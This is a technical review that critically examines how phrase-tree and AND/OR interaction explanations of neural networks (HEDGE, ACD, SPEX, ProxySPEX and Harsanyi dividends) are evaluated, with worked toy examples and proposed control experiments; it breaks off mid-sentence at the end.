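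With an LSTM, HEDGE scored 0.020 on SST and 0.050 on IMDB, while ACD scored 0.015 and 0.038. The gaps are only 0.5 and 1.2 percentage points of probability. Chen and colleagues conclude that HEDGE is good at capturing important phrases, but they report no significance test or margin of error. Assuming the falls had a standard deviation of 0.1 across texts, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.003 on either dataset. The SST gap could then easily be due to chance, though the IMDB gap probably would not be. With a standard deviation of 0.2, both would be in doubt.

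The scores are also small. Deleting 20% of the words lowered the LSTM's probability on SST by 45.8 points, but scattering the words of HEDGE's best span lowered it by only 2 points. Either the LSTM hardly uses the arrangement of the words in those spans, or HEDGE picked the wrong spans.

BERT had much higher scores, 0.124 on SST and 0.103 on IMDB. Chen and colleagues call them "significantly higher" than those of the other networks, again without a test, and infer that BERT tends to use context more. A second group's results do not support this. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, proposed another way of growing trees and compared it with their own reimplementation of HEDGE. These are the cohesion-scores on SST from both papers:

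| Explanation | LSTM | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACD, original comparison | 0.015 | – | – |
| HEDGE, original comparison | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.124 |
| HEDGE, reimplemented | 0.004 | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| Interaction trees | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.037 |

When Zhang and colleagues tested HEDGE on BERT, its score was about a quarter of the originally published figure. With interaction trees, BERT scored about the same as the LSTM and well below the CNN. The two groups trained different networks (one LSTM has one layer and the other has two), which may explain some of the difference. But if a method's score can vary this much between papers, a lead of 0.005 is weak evidence that one method is better. Interaction trees beat HEDGE on all five networks Zhang and colleagues tested, but by only 0.002 to 0.004 on three of them.

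### What scattering disturbs

Scattering a phrase's words can lower the probability for reasons other than breaking up the phrase, because the scrambled sentence is ungrammatical and the reinserted words can split up other phrases. For example, if "waste" lands between "not" and "bad" elsewhere in a review, the model may miss that negation, which is unrelated to "waste of good".

Span length also affects the cohesion-score. Chen and colleagues mention that HEDGE and ACD can give very long top features. They capped the length at five words when they showed features to people, but they describe no such cap for the cohesion-score. Scattering a 15-word span in a 20-word sentence scrambles nearly the whole sentence, so a method that prefers long spans has an advantage. The top span may also be a single word, in which case the test moves only that word and involves no phrase.

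The cohesion-score tests only the top span of the 38 that HEDGE scores in a 20-word sentence, so it provides little evidence about the tree, even when that span is a real phrase.

A low cohesion-score can also be misleading. Suppose a model ignores word order and classifies a text as negative whenever it contains both "not" and "good". The two words interact strongly, and masking either one removes the effect. But scattering them through the text changes nothing, so a correct explanation gets a cohesion-score of exactly zero. The cohesion-score measures how much the output depends on the words' arrangement, whereas the Harsanyi dividend and HEDGE's own interaction formula measure the effect of the words being present together.

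Several controls would make the score easier to interpret:

- **Scatter a random span** of the same length from the same sentence, and report the difference. This accounts for length and for most of the damage to grammar.
- **Move the top span intact** to a random position. This disturbs the context but leaves the phrase whole, so any extra fall from scattering is better evidence about the phrase.
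- **Shift the span by one word**, for example from "waste of good" to "of good performance". If the tree has put the boundaries in the right place, scattering the shifted span should do less harm.
- **Scatter every node in the tree**, and check whether the nodes with the strongest claimed interactions also show the largest falls.

Neither paper reports these controls, and some later work on trees does not test phrases at all. *PE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) maps words into a curved space, then builds a tree that can group non-adjacent words. Its AOPC evaluation ranks single words with a formula that does not use the finished tree, so the result has the same limitation as HEDGE's deletion scores.

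### Trees with a known answer

Nobody knows the true grouping of words inside BERT, so Zhang and colleagues also tested their trees on models they had built themselves, 2,048 Boolean functions of 11 yes-or-no inputs. Half of the functions joined the inputs into AND groups and then joined those groups by OR, and the other half did the reverse. The researchers measured recall, the percentage of the true groups that appear in the extracted tree.

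| Method | AND groups joined by OR | OR groups joined by AND |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction trees | 96.6 | 98.9 |
| HEDGE | 99.8 | 0.0 |

Random trees averaged 27.8 across both kinds. HEDGE probably scored zero because of the sign in its formula. When either of two inputs is enough to make the output 1, their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. HEDGE cuts where the interaction is lowest, so it separates the inputs that belong together. A baseline that merged the pair with the largest signed interaction also scored zero on these functions, but it reached 61.2 when it used absolute values. In a review that contains "boring and disappointing", HEDGE could therefore separate the two words early because either one is enough for a negative prediction.

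This is the most direct test of tree structure in these papers, because a tree can be judged right or wrong. But the functions are tiny, so success on them does not guarantee success on a trained language network.

Interaction trees use absolute values too. The interaction benefit of two groups is the Shapley value of the pair treated as one player, minus the sum of the values each group would have if the other were absent. In "not very good", with the invented scores used earlier, it is −1 for "not" and "very", 0 for "very" and "good", and −4 for "not" and "good". The method joins only neighbouring groups, so it starts with "not very", even though "not" and "good" interact most strongly.

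On SST, Zhang and colleagues divided each benefit by the total strength of the effects around the pair, then counted how often a pair with a gap beat the chosen merge. Over the first five merges, this occurred in 0% to 3% of cases for BERT and 6% to 19% for the LSTM. The contiguity rule therefore excluded a better merge less often for BERT than for the LSTM, although Ju and colleagues had argued that the rule suits transformers such as BERT especially badly. SST contains only single sentences, though, and distant words may matter more in tasks with pairs of sentences.

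The extracted trees also differed from parse trees. On SST, the overlap between BERT's trees and parse trees, measured by an F1 score out of 100, was 17.7, compared with 16.3 for random trees. On a task about whether sentences are grammatical, it was 36.1, compared with 15.1 for random trees. Some methods take their phrases from a parse tree, as Jin and colleagues did for movie reviews. The resulting scores may be accurate for each phrase, but if Zhang and colleagues' trees are right, the network does not group the words in most of those phrases together.

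### A score for any group of words

A more direct measure is the share of a group's influence that comes from the whole group acting together. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, define it from a complete list of AND and OR interactions. They split the size of each interaction equally among its members, then calculate

Q(S) = (S's share of interactions that contain all of S) / (S's share of all interactions that involve any of S).

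Q runs from 0 to 1. Using the AND dividends from the earlier table, "not good" receives 3 from its own interaction and two thirds of 2 from the trio, for a total of 4.33. Its share of all the dividends that involve "not" or "good" is 7.83, so Q is 4.33 / 7.83, or 0.55. "Very good" gets 0.40 and "not very" gets 0.31. Unlike the cohesion-score, Q can compare groups of words that are not all adjacent, and it would detect an interaction in a model that ignores word order.

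Zheng and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce 20 functions with known interactions. Groups of inputs that always acted together had an average Q of 0.948, groups that sometimes did averaged 0.590, and groups that never did averaged 0.013. For real text, they compared phrases that people would recognise with random groups of words. In BERT-large, "mesmerizing performances" had a Q of 0.743, while "rivaling blair", which cuts the name "blair witch" in half, had a Q of 0.425. The random groups serve the same purpose as the shifted span suggested above, and the difference is in the right direction. But 0.425 is far from zero, and it isn't clear how high Q must be before a phrase counts as a unit.

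Computing Q also requires the model's output on every subset of the words, so Zheng and colleagues selected ten words by hand from each sentence. Q depends on the choice of baseline values and on the division into AND and OR parts.

### The same phrase in different sentences

Another test is the context independence that Jin and colleagues require of a phrase's score. Contextual decomposition (CD) and ACD both fail it.

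Suppose a phrase contributes 2 to the input of a ReLU unit. Under CD's averaging rule, the phrase's score is 1 if the context contributes −3, but 2 if the context contributes +1. ACD's newer rule removes this dependence on context, but it still divides the bias in proportion to the sizes of the phrase's and context's contributions, so the context can still affect the phrase's score. With a bias of 1, that score is 3 if the context contributes 0 and 2.25 if it contributes 6.

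SOC meets the condition only approximately, since it varies just the nearby words. HEDGE meets it almost automatically, because it runs the model on the span by itself. The Shapley values in interaction trees do not meet it, and are not meant to. For example, "very good" scores 3 alone, but its Shapley value as a player in "not very good" is only 0.5, because half the weight goes to the case with "not" present.

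Context independence is a sensible requirement for a diagram of how phrases combine, but meeting it doesn't show that the diagram is faithful to the network. A fixed list of sentiment words would meet it perfectly without using the network at all. To find out whether CD's dependence on context is a minor problem or a serious one, an experimenter could place one phrase in a few hundred sentences and measure how much its CD score varies.

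### Stability under attack

Singh and colleagues tested whole hierarchies on images using adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to change the network's prediction. They applied five attacks to handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, ranked the pixels by the order in which they joined the ACD hierarchy before and after each attack, and correlated the two rankings. Because each hierarchy is specific to a class, they averaged the results for the original and new predictions. For comparison, they built hierarchies by the same procedure but scored groups of pixels by occlusion, the fall in output when a group is blanked out.

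| Attack | ACD | Occlusion tree |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.762 | 0.259 |
| Gradient | 0.662 | 0.196 |
| FGSM | 0.590 | 0.131 |
| Boundary | 0.684 | 0.155 |
| DeepFool | 0.694 | 0.202 |

Each figure is an average over 100 predictions. Singh and colleagues infer that ACD captures fundamental features of an image and largely ignores spurious noise.

ACD is clearly the more stable method here, but stability is not necessarily a merit in this experiment. The attack changed the network's answer, so its computation must have changed too, and a faithful explanation should reflect that. A ranking of pixels by brightness would barely change under a small attack and would score close to 1, although it ignores the network. The occlusion tree may score low because its scores are noisy, or because it follows the network's real sensitivity to the altered pixels. The correlation does not show which.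 It also compares only the order in which pixels joined, so two trees with different groups could still correlate closely.

A better test would change the network and keep the image fixed. The weakened copy of the digit classifier that Singh and colleagues made for their study with people would be suitable. They shuffled 25% of its weights, which cut its accuracy from 97.7% to 79.6%. If ACD produced nearly the same hierarchies for both networks, its stability would come mostly from the images.

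## How well a few interactions reproduce the model's output

An interaction list is easier to check than a phrase tree because an experimenter can use it to predict the model's output on any masked version of the input. The experimenter adds up the effects of all interactions whose features are still visible, runs the model on that version, and compares the two results. How much a good match proves depends on how many interactions the list keeps.

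### The complete list always matches

A list with all 2^n dividends matches the model exactly on all 2^n masked inputs. The proof is short. When the set S is visible, the prediction is the sum of I(T) over every subset T of S. Each I(T) is itself a sum of model outputs with alternating signs, so we can collect the terms that contain the output for one particular subset L. Their total coefficient is

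Σ (−1)^(|T|−|L|) = (1 − 1)^(|S|−|L|), summed over every T that contains L and lies within S.

This is 0 for every L smaller than S and 1 for L = S, so only the model's output on S remains.

The proof works equally well for an untrained network or a table of 2^n random numbers, because it only rewrites 2^n numbers as 2^n other numbers. Exact matching is therefore not evidence that a network works by detecting these combinations.

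Lists that mix AND and OR interactions have even more freedom, since someone must first divide every output into an AND part and an OR part. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, point out that the list matches every masked output however the division is made. One of their examples is a function of five yes-or-no inputs:

(1 and 2 and 3) + (2 and 3) + (3 and 4) + (4 or 5).

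Three AND interactions and one OR interaction describe the output exactly, but so do six AND interactions. The usual search looks for the division between AND and OR interactions with the smallest total effect. Researchers ran it twice on the same BERT model and input, from different starting values, and kept the 100 strongest interactions of each type. The two lists overlapped by only 21%. Matching the outputs cannot show which list is right, so the researchers propose looking for interactions that several networks share.

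### How many interactions are enough

The empirical claim is that a few interactions suffice. At their 5% threshold, Li and Zhang found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input. Their inputs had few features:

- tic-tac-toe boards, with 9 squares;
- motorbikes as three-dimensional point clouds, with 9 parts such as the seat and the front wheel;
- photographs of faces, with 9 parts such as the nose and the chin;
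- handwritten threes, with 8 to 10 parts;
- a table of Wi-Fi signal strengths.

Nine features have 512 subsets, so 20 to 80 interactions are 4% to 16% of the possible ones. An explanation that lists them still has two to nine times as many numbers as there are features.

The count also puts no useful limit on the error. If a list drops 432 interactions, each just under 5% as strong as the largest, they could add up to almost 22 times the largest. In Li and Zhang's plots of average strength, most of the dropped interactions are close to zero, so the real errors are probably far smaller, but it is better to measure them directly.

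The "not very good" example shows why the measurement should include masked inputs. Suppose we keep only the dividends with an absolute value above 1, which are 2 for "good", −3 for "not good" and −2 for all three words together.

| Words kept | Model's score | Score from the short list |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | 0 |
| very | 0 | 0 |
| good | 2 | 2 |
| not, very | −1 | 0 |
| not, good | −2 | −1 |
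| very, good | 3 | 2 |
| not, very, good | −3 | −3 |

The short list gets the full phrase exactly right, but only because the two missing dividends, −1 for "not" and 1 for "very good", cancel. It gets four of the eight inputs wrong. The usual summary is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the outputs and their mean).

Here R² is 1 − 4/27.5, or about 0.85. A perfect match gives an R² of 1, always predicting the mean gives 0, and anything worse than that gives a negative value.

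Shapley values do much worse. They also add up to −3 for the full phrase, but they predict all eight outputs with an R² of only 0.21. The best possible set of three word scores plus a constant reaches 0.67. Matching the output for the full phrase is thus a much weaker test than matching the masked outputs.

### SPEX

A group mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, applied this stronger test to language models. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, build a surrogate, a simple formula that stands in for the model on masked versions of one input. They use Fourier coefficients instead of dividends:

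f(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S∩T|) · F(T), summed over every set T of features.

The formula adds F(T) when an even number of T's features are visible and subtracts it when the number is odd. It takes this form because dividends amplify noise. A dividend of order k combines 2^k outputs, so if the noise in those outputs is independent, the noise in the dividend has 2^k times the variance of the noise in a single output. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm for finding dividends failed in practice for this reason. Li and Zhang also found that high-order interactions are more sensitive to noise. When they added adversarial noise to images of digits, their measure of sensitivity was 0.81 for single features and 14.89 for interactions of order six.

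For "not very good", the largest Fourier coefficients are 1.5 for "not" and −1 for "not good". These two and a constant of −0.25 give an R² of 0.95, which beats the three dividends above. But a good surrogate can still give a misleading list of AND interactions. The conversion is

I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T), summed over every T that contains S.

The trio's dividend is −2, which is −8 times its Fourier coefficient of 0.25. Dropping the coefficient because it looks negligible would remove the trio's interaction and change the dividend for "not good" from −3 to −4.

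With hundreds of features, nobody can compute every coefficient. SPEX finds the large ones as follows:

1. Run the model on a structured set of masks, chosen so that the coefficients fall into groups and the outputs reveal each group's total.
2. Repeat with shifted masks. A shift flips a coefficient's sign or leaves it alone, depending on which features belong to its set.
3. Where one coefficient dominates a group, use the pattern of signs to identify its set. An error-correcting code, a tool from digital communications, makes this possible despite noise from the smaller coefficients.
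4. Subtract the coefficients found so far and search again.

Step 3 assumes sparsity, meaning that few coefficients are large, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail otherwise. In their main tests, the method ran the model 16,128 to 43,008 times per input.

They tested it with DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, on 160 film reviews, and with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 100 examples from each of two question-answering datasets: DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic, and HotpotQA, which requires facts from several articles. The features were words for the reviews and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA. For the questions, the output measured how readily the model would generate its original answer. The table gives the average R² on 10,000 random masks per input.

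| Task | Features | SPEX | Best single-feature method | Best other interaction method | Terms in SPEX's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 150 |
| Reviews | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | – | 100 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – | 82 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 77 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | – | 57 |
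| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 108 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 96 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – | 73 |

The single-feature methods are LIME, SHAP (an estimate of Shapley values) and Banzhaf values (from a linear fit to random masks). Among the other interaction methods, Faith-Banzhaf was always the best. It fits every interaction up to a fixed order and becomes too slow for long inputs.

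The perfect score on the shortest reviews is weak evidence that a few interactions are enough. A text of 14 words has only 16,384 masked versions, fewer than the number of runs SPEX used at that length, and the surrogates kept 37% of all possible terms on average. The result on long reviews is more impressive, since 82 terms reproduced 71% of the variation for texts of more than a thousand words. On DROP, though, the surrogates failed to reproduce between a third and half of the variation. Many small interactions may explain part of that gap, but some of the shortfall on these tasks comes from SPEX's search, since fitting every interaction up to order three on HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences scored 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX.

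SHAP scored −0.25 on reviews of 32 to 63 words and −17.31 on the longest reviews. Kang and colleagues explain that Shapley values are meant to add up to the unmasked output, which is the weakness the toy example shows.

Random masks hide about half of the features, so these scores mostly describe how the model behaves on half-blank text. One case study instead removed the final sentence of a question about a runaway trolley that is heading away from the people on the track. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the full question correctly only 11.8% of the time. The final sentence warns that pulling the lever could cause strain, which should favor the correct answer of leaving the lever alone. But SPEX gave many of the sentence's words a negative effect on that answer, and removing the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. In this one example, the surrogate's prediction held on text that a person might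 write.

### ProxySPEX and a different kind of hierarchy

In *ProxySPEX*, largely the same researchers (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) later reduced the number of model runs. They ran the model on randomly masked inputs and trained gradient boosted trees to predict its outputs. These are a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. They then calculated the Fourier coefficients of the trained trees and kept the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy on reviews and image captions.

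They tested four tasks:

| Task | Model | Features per input |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | DistilBERT | 256–512 words |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64–128 sentences |
| DROP | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 256–512 words |
| Captioned images (MS-COCO) | CLIP-ViT-B/32 | 60–85 image patches and words |

The ProxySPEX experiments compared the method with SPEX and the LASSO, a linear model that sets most feature scores to zero. For an input with n features, each method could use between 2n·log₂(n) and 8n·log₂(n) masks, which is about 4,100 to 16,400 for a 256-word review. The experiments measured faithfulness as R² on 1,000 new masks per input. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than single-feature methods on average, and it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. At these smaller mask counts, SPEX was competitive with the LASSO only near the top of the range. SPEX's advantage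 over linear scores therefore depends on a number of runs that would take a lot of compute for a large model.

ProxySPEX relies on the finding that when a high-order interaction is large, its lower-order subsets usually are too, which the researchers call hierarchical structure. To measure this, Butler and colleagues took the feature sets with the k largest coefficients, removed one feature at a time from each, and counted how often the smaller set was also among the k largest. For "not good", the smaller sets are "not" and "good". The rate was consistently above 80% on 20 samples from the review and captioning tasks.

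Unlike the phrases in a tree, the interactions in this hierarchy can partly overlap. An interaction list can contain "not very", "very good" and "not good", but a tree cannot include both "not very" and "very good", because two phrases in a tree are either separate or one contains the other. A tree also contains smaller phrases inside larger ones by construction, whereas Butler and colleagues had to check whether the smaller sets had large coefficients.

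The finding also depends partly on the use of Fourier coefficients. A model that outputs 1 when three words are all present and 0 otherwise has a single non-zero dividend, for the trio, and no lower-order AND effects. But all eight of its Fourier coefficients have the same size, 1/8, so its rate would be 100%. A high rate justifies using boosted trees to find the coefficients, but it doesn't show that lower-order AND interactions accompany higher-order ones.

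### When a short list is guaranteed

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, set out conditions under which the list of AND interactions must be short. Let ū(m) be the average output with m features visible, minus the output with everything masked. The conditions are:

1. No interaction involves more than M features.
2. ū(m) never falls as m rises, so the model is on average more confident when it receives more of the input.
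3. For any smaller number m′, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p · ū(m), where p is a positive constant. With p = 1, half of the features must preserve at least half of the output on average.

The number of salient interactions of order k then grows no faster than about n^(p+δ) / (τ·|η|). Here τ is the threshold for counting an interaction, δ is a correction term, and η is the sum of the order-k effects divided by the sum of their absolute values. If positive and negative effects nearly cancel, η is close to zero and the bound becomes very loose.

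Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, using ten words from each sentence as features. They found p was about 0.9 to 1.5.

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that meet condition 2 | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Average number of salient interactions | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Average upper limit from the proof | 198 | 293 | 184 |

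The limits are informative because they are below 1,024, the number of subsets of ten words, but they are about six to seven times too high. With M set to 9, condition 1 ruled out only the interaction of all ten words. Inputs that failed condition 2 had longer lists, averaging 43, 80 and 66, but these were still short. So the conditions are sufficient for sparsity but apparently not necessary.

Ren and colleagues attribute the failures of condition 2 to language models that are not fully trained, but ordinary negation could also cause them. In "not very good", the average score for the negative label is 0 with no words visible, −0.33 with one, 0 with two and 3 with all three. The average falls at first because "good" on its own lowers the score for that label, and further training should not change this.

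The proof also excludes some cases by design. Random noise in the outputs creates many interactions, and so does a rule such as "any blue patch means sky", which takes one OR interaction but many AND interactions to express. The same problem arises for a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of features are visible and −1 when the number is even. All its dividends are non-zero, and with ten features the largest has a magnitude of 1,024, although the output never exceeds 1. A Fourier surrogate needs only one term for this model, so whether a network counts as sparse depends on the formula used to describe it.

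The proof of sparsity covers only AND interactions. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that nobody has proved sparsity for AND and OR interactions used together, although its experiments found only about 21.8 salient interactions per handwritten digit.

### Interactions in fine-tuned language models

In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use AND and OR interactions to study supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a language model further on example answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on datasets of emotions, legal reasoning and general instructions. The features were words sampled from each prompt, and the output was the model's confidence in a given answer.

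The paper claims that the interactions are faithful because they predict the output on all 2^n masked prompts to within a small error, ε. It supports this with the matching theorem for AND and OR interactions and with experiments in an appendix, but the main text doesn't give a value for ε. The theorem guarantees a match for any model when all its interactions are included, so the informative figure would be the error after the weak interactions are removed. For sparsity, the paper cites the proof by Ren and colleagues and reports that a typical input has 50 to 150 interactions.

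Their main result casts doubt on the idea that each interaction is a piece of the model's reasoning. Most of the interactions that fine-tuning removed involved many words, had positive and negative effects that largely cancelled, and were less likely to appear in another model. They call these noise. Fine-tuning removed them in roughly the first 1,000 steps, and further training mostly added new ones of the same kind. If this is right, a list can need many noise interactions to reproduce the model's outputs on masked inputs. An accurate list would then include both stable patterns and accidents of training, and its R² could not distinguish them.

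### Baseline values and the choice of features

All of these results depend on what replaces a masked feature. Suppose a model multiplies two numbers, and the input is 2 and 3. With a baseline of 0 for both, the pair has the only non-zero dividend, which is 6. With a baseline of 1, the dividends are 1 for the empty set, 1 for the first number, 2 for the second and 2 for the pair. Each set of dividends exactly reproduces the model's output on every input masked with its baseline, but the pair accounts for all 6 of the output when the baseline is 0 and only 2 when it is 1.

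The studies above replaced masked features with different values, so their counts of interactions are not directly comparable. Kang and colleagues replaced masked words with the token for unknown words and blurred the masked parts of images, while the fine-tuning study replaced each masked word's vector with one meant to carry no information. Hase and colleagues also objected to deletion tests because outputs on unfamiliar masked text depend on chance details of training. That objection is more serious here because, with ten features, 1,023 of the 1,024 inputs used to compute a list of dividends contain at least one mask.

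The choice of features matters just as much. When researchers pick ten words from a longer text, they mask only those ten, and the effects of the other words merge into theirs. If "very" is always visible in "not very good", the dividends are −1 for "not", 3 for "good" and −5 for "not good". The interaction between "not" and "good" changes from −3 to −5, even though the model is the same. Treating "very good" as a single feature gives the same three numbers.

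For photographs of faces, Li and Zhang replaced the hand-marked parts with regions outlined by an algorithm. The interactions were still sparse, so hand-marking alone does not explain the short lists. A similar test for baselines would extract the list several times with different baselines and report how many of the strongest interactions remain.

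## Whether the same interactions recur across inputs and models

A list of interactions can reproduce a network's outputs on one input and still be peculiar to that input. Li and Zhang worried that the dividend might be only a mathematical transformation, so they checked whether the same interactions recurred. A list of salient interactions contains a small fraction of all possible feature sets, so the lists for two photographs would have little in common if their contents were arbitrary. Combinations that recur in other inputs of the same class, and in other networks trained for the same task, are more likely to come from something the networks learned.

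### Measures of recurrence

Dictionary coverage compares inputs. Li and Zhang count how often each interaction is salient across the inputs of one class and put the k most frequent ones into a dictionary, D_k. If Ω_x is the set of salient interactions for input x, then

coverage(k) = average over x of |D_k ∩ Ω_x| / |Ω_x|.

If a photograph has 25 salient interactions and the dictionary contains 18 of them, its coverage is 0.72.

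Overlap compares two networks, A and B, on the same input:

overlap = |Ω_A ∩ Ω_B| / |Ω_A|, averaged over inputs.

Sign consistency measures whether an interaction pushes the output in the same direction each time. Among the inputs of one class on which S is salient, let m⁺ be the number where its effect is positive and m⁻ the number where it is negative. Then

consistency(S) = max(m⁺, m⁻) / (m⁺ + m⁻).

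An interaction's score is the share of the inputs for which it is salient on which it has its more common sign. An interaction that is salient for 20 motorbikes and positive for 17 of them scores 0.85. Li and Zhang average this score over all interactions, giving more weight to frequent ones. The lowest possible score is 0.5. Rare interactions score high even if their signs are random, since an interaction that is salient for one input always scores 1, and one that is salient for two averages 0.75.

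### Boards, faces and motorbikes

Li and Zhang trained small five-layer networks on tic-tac-toe boards and Wi-Fi signals. They trained standard image networks, such as AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-13, to recognise handwritten threes, eyeglasses on faces, and birds. PointNet and PointNet++ classified three-dimensional objects. Every network was at least 95% accurate.

Li and Zhang found that dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions covered about 60% to 80% of the salient ones when they raised the salience threshold from 5% to 10% of the strongest effect. At 5%, they needed 40 to 150 interactions for the same coverage. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, ran a similar test with AND and OR interactions, and 100 of them covered 83.0% for faces and 68.7% for motorbikes. The second test is not an independent replication,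 because Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University is an author of both papers and of the other two papers on recurrence discussed here.

Chance alone produces some coverage. Nine features have only 512 subsets, so a dictionary of 100 contains about a fifth of them. Li and Zhang also measure coverage on the same inputs they used to build the dictionary. If 50 faces each had 40 salient sets chosen at random, some sets would come up more often by luck, and the 100 most frequent would cover about 34% of each face's list. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The real coverage was roughly twice as high, so random lists cannot explain it.

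A dictionary of the smallest feature sets would be a harder baseline to beat. Nine features give 45 single features and pairs, and 84 triples. A dictionary of 100 could therefore hold all the singles and pairs plus 55 triples, and building it would require no knowledge of the network. If most salient interactions are small, this dictionary would do well too.

Coverage also requires features that correspond across inputs. Li and Zhang marked the parts of the faces and digits by hand and refined existing labels for the motorbikes, so "left eye" or "front wheel" is the same feature in every image. Interactions can only involve marked parts. For example, the face networks detect eyeglasses, but glasses are not among the nine marked parts, so any effect they have must be attributed to the eyes, the nose or another marked part.

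For face regions outlined by an algorithm, Li and Zhang reported that the interactions still transferred between photographs, but they supported this with pictures and gave no coverage figure. Sentences have no fixed alignment, since the third word of one review doesn't correspond to the third word of another. For text, they gave only examples, such as "It is not too fast and not too slow", where a sentiment network had a positive interaction for each "not too", with effects of 6.49 and 4.87.

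The choice of class also matters. For tic-tac-toe, Li and Zhang built the dictionary only from boards that X had won through the middle row. These boards share the same three decisive squares, so an accurate network is likely to respond to the same combination on each. Including boards won in the seven other ways would probably have required a longer dictionary.

Sign consistency was usually above 0.8. On the five motorbikes that Li and Zhang show, the combination of light, front wheel and middle frame always raised the score for "motorbike". This result, too, needs a better comparison than 0.5. The output is the score for the correct class, and the networks are nearly always right, so positive effects may be more common overall. If 70% of all salient effects were positive, even interactions with no consistent direction would have an average sign consistency of at least 0.7.

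For overlap, Li and Zhang kept the second network's threshold at 5% and raised the first network's from 5% to 30%. Overlap rose from about 0.5 to about 0.95. They give exact figures for pairs of networks trained on handwritten threes:

| First network's threshold | Two VGG-13 networks | Two VGG-16 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 15% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.91 | 0.88 |
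| 25% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Stronger interactions are therefore more likely to appear in both networks. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, raised the 5% figures to 0.66 and 0.62 but made little difference at high thresholds. Random sets of the same size usually overlapped by less than 0.05.

### How much overlap chance would produce

That random baseline is too easy to beat. Li and Zhang drew the sets from all 2^n subsets, most of which are large when n is ten, while real salient interactions may be mostly small. With ten features and 40 salient interactions in each network, chance overlap is 40/1,024, or about 0.04, if all 1,024 subsets are equally likely. If the salient interactions were all single features or pairs, there would be only 10 + 45 = 55 possible sets, and chance overlap would be 40/55, or about 0.73. Two networks that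 shared only a tendency toward small sets would then overlap more than the VGG pairs did at the 5% threshold.

Real lists mix several orders. The general formula is

chance overlap = (1/a) · Σ a_k · b_k / C(n, k), summed over every order k,

where a_k and b_k are the numbers of salient interactions of order k in the two networks, a is the total for the first network, and C(n, k) is the number of possible sets of k features. Suppose that each network has 8 single features, 20 pairs, 10 triples and 2 sets of four. Chance overlap is then 0.40, ten times the figure for uniformly random sets. These counts are invented, and lists with more large sets would have a lower chance overlap.

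Order could also explain part of the rise with the threshold. As the first network's threshold goes up, its list shrinks while the second network's list stays the same. If only single features remain on the first list, and the second list contains 8 of the 10 single features, chance overlap is 0.8. The uniform baseline does not account for this, because it depends only on the length of the second list.

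A simple way to build a baseline matched by order is to shuffle the feature names in one network's list, count the overlap again, and repeat this many times. Shuffling keeps the number of interactions of each order and changes only which features are combined. Li and Zhang do not report such a test, so it's unclear how much of the overlap they found comes from the networks learning the same combinations.

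### Noisy data and a colour shortcut

They do report three cases in which they expected networks not to learn transferable interactions. In the first two, they damaged the Wi-Fi training data and trained a new five-layer network at each level of damage:

- **Label noise:** they gave a growing share of the training samples random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them.
- **Input noise:** they replaced each input x with (1 − δ)·x + δ·ε, where ε is random noise and δ runs from 0 to 1.

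Damaging the training data lowered dictionary coverage and sign consistency in both experiments. This is better evidence than the comparison with random sets that the formula alone does not produce recurrence, because the formula and the number of possible sets stayed the same and only the training data changed. But the damage may also have shifted the networks towards larger sets. There are many more large sets than small ones, so a dictionary of fixed size would then cover less, even if nothing else the networks had in common changed.

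In the third case, Li and Zhang introduced a shortcut by colouring the birds blue and the background samples red, so that colour alone was enough to tell them apart. They then measured the share of total salient strength that came from interactions among several image patches. This share was usually low for networks trained on the coloured images. Li and Zhang conclude that these networks collapsed to a simple model that didn't encode interactions between patches.

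The experiment shows that interactions can disappear when a task does not need them, but it does not measure recurrence. The effects of single blue patches could recur on every bird and in every network, which would make both coverage and overlap high. These measures therefore cannot distinguish a shortcut that all networks learn from real knowledge about birds.

### Extracting interactions that several models share

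For lists that combine AND and OR interactions, whether the same interactions recur also depends on how they are extracted. Many divisions into AND and OR parts fit a model's outputs equally well, so Chen and colleagues look for divisions that make the lists of several models agree.

For every masked input, they write

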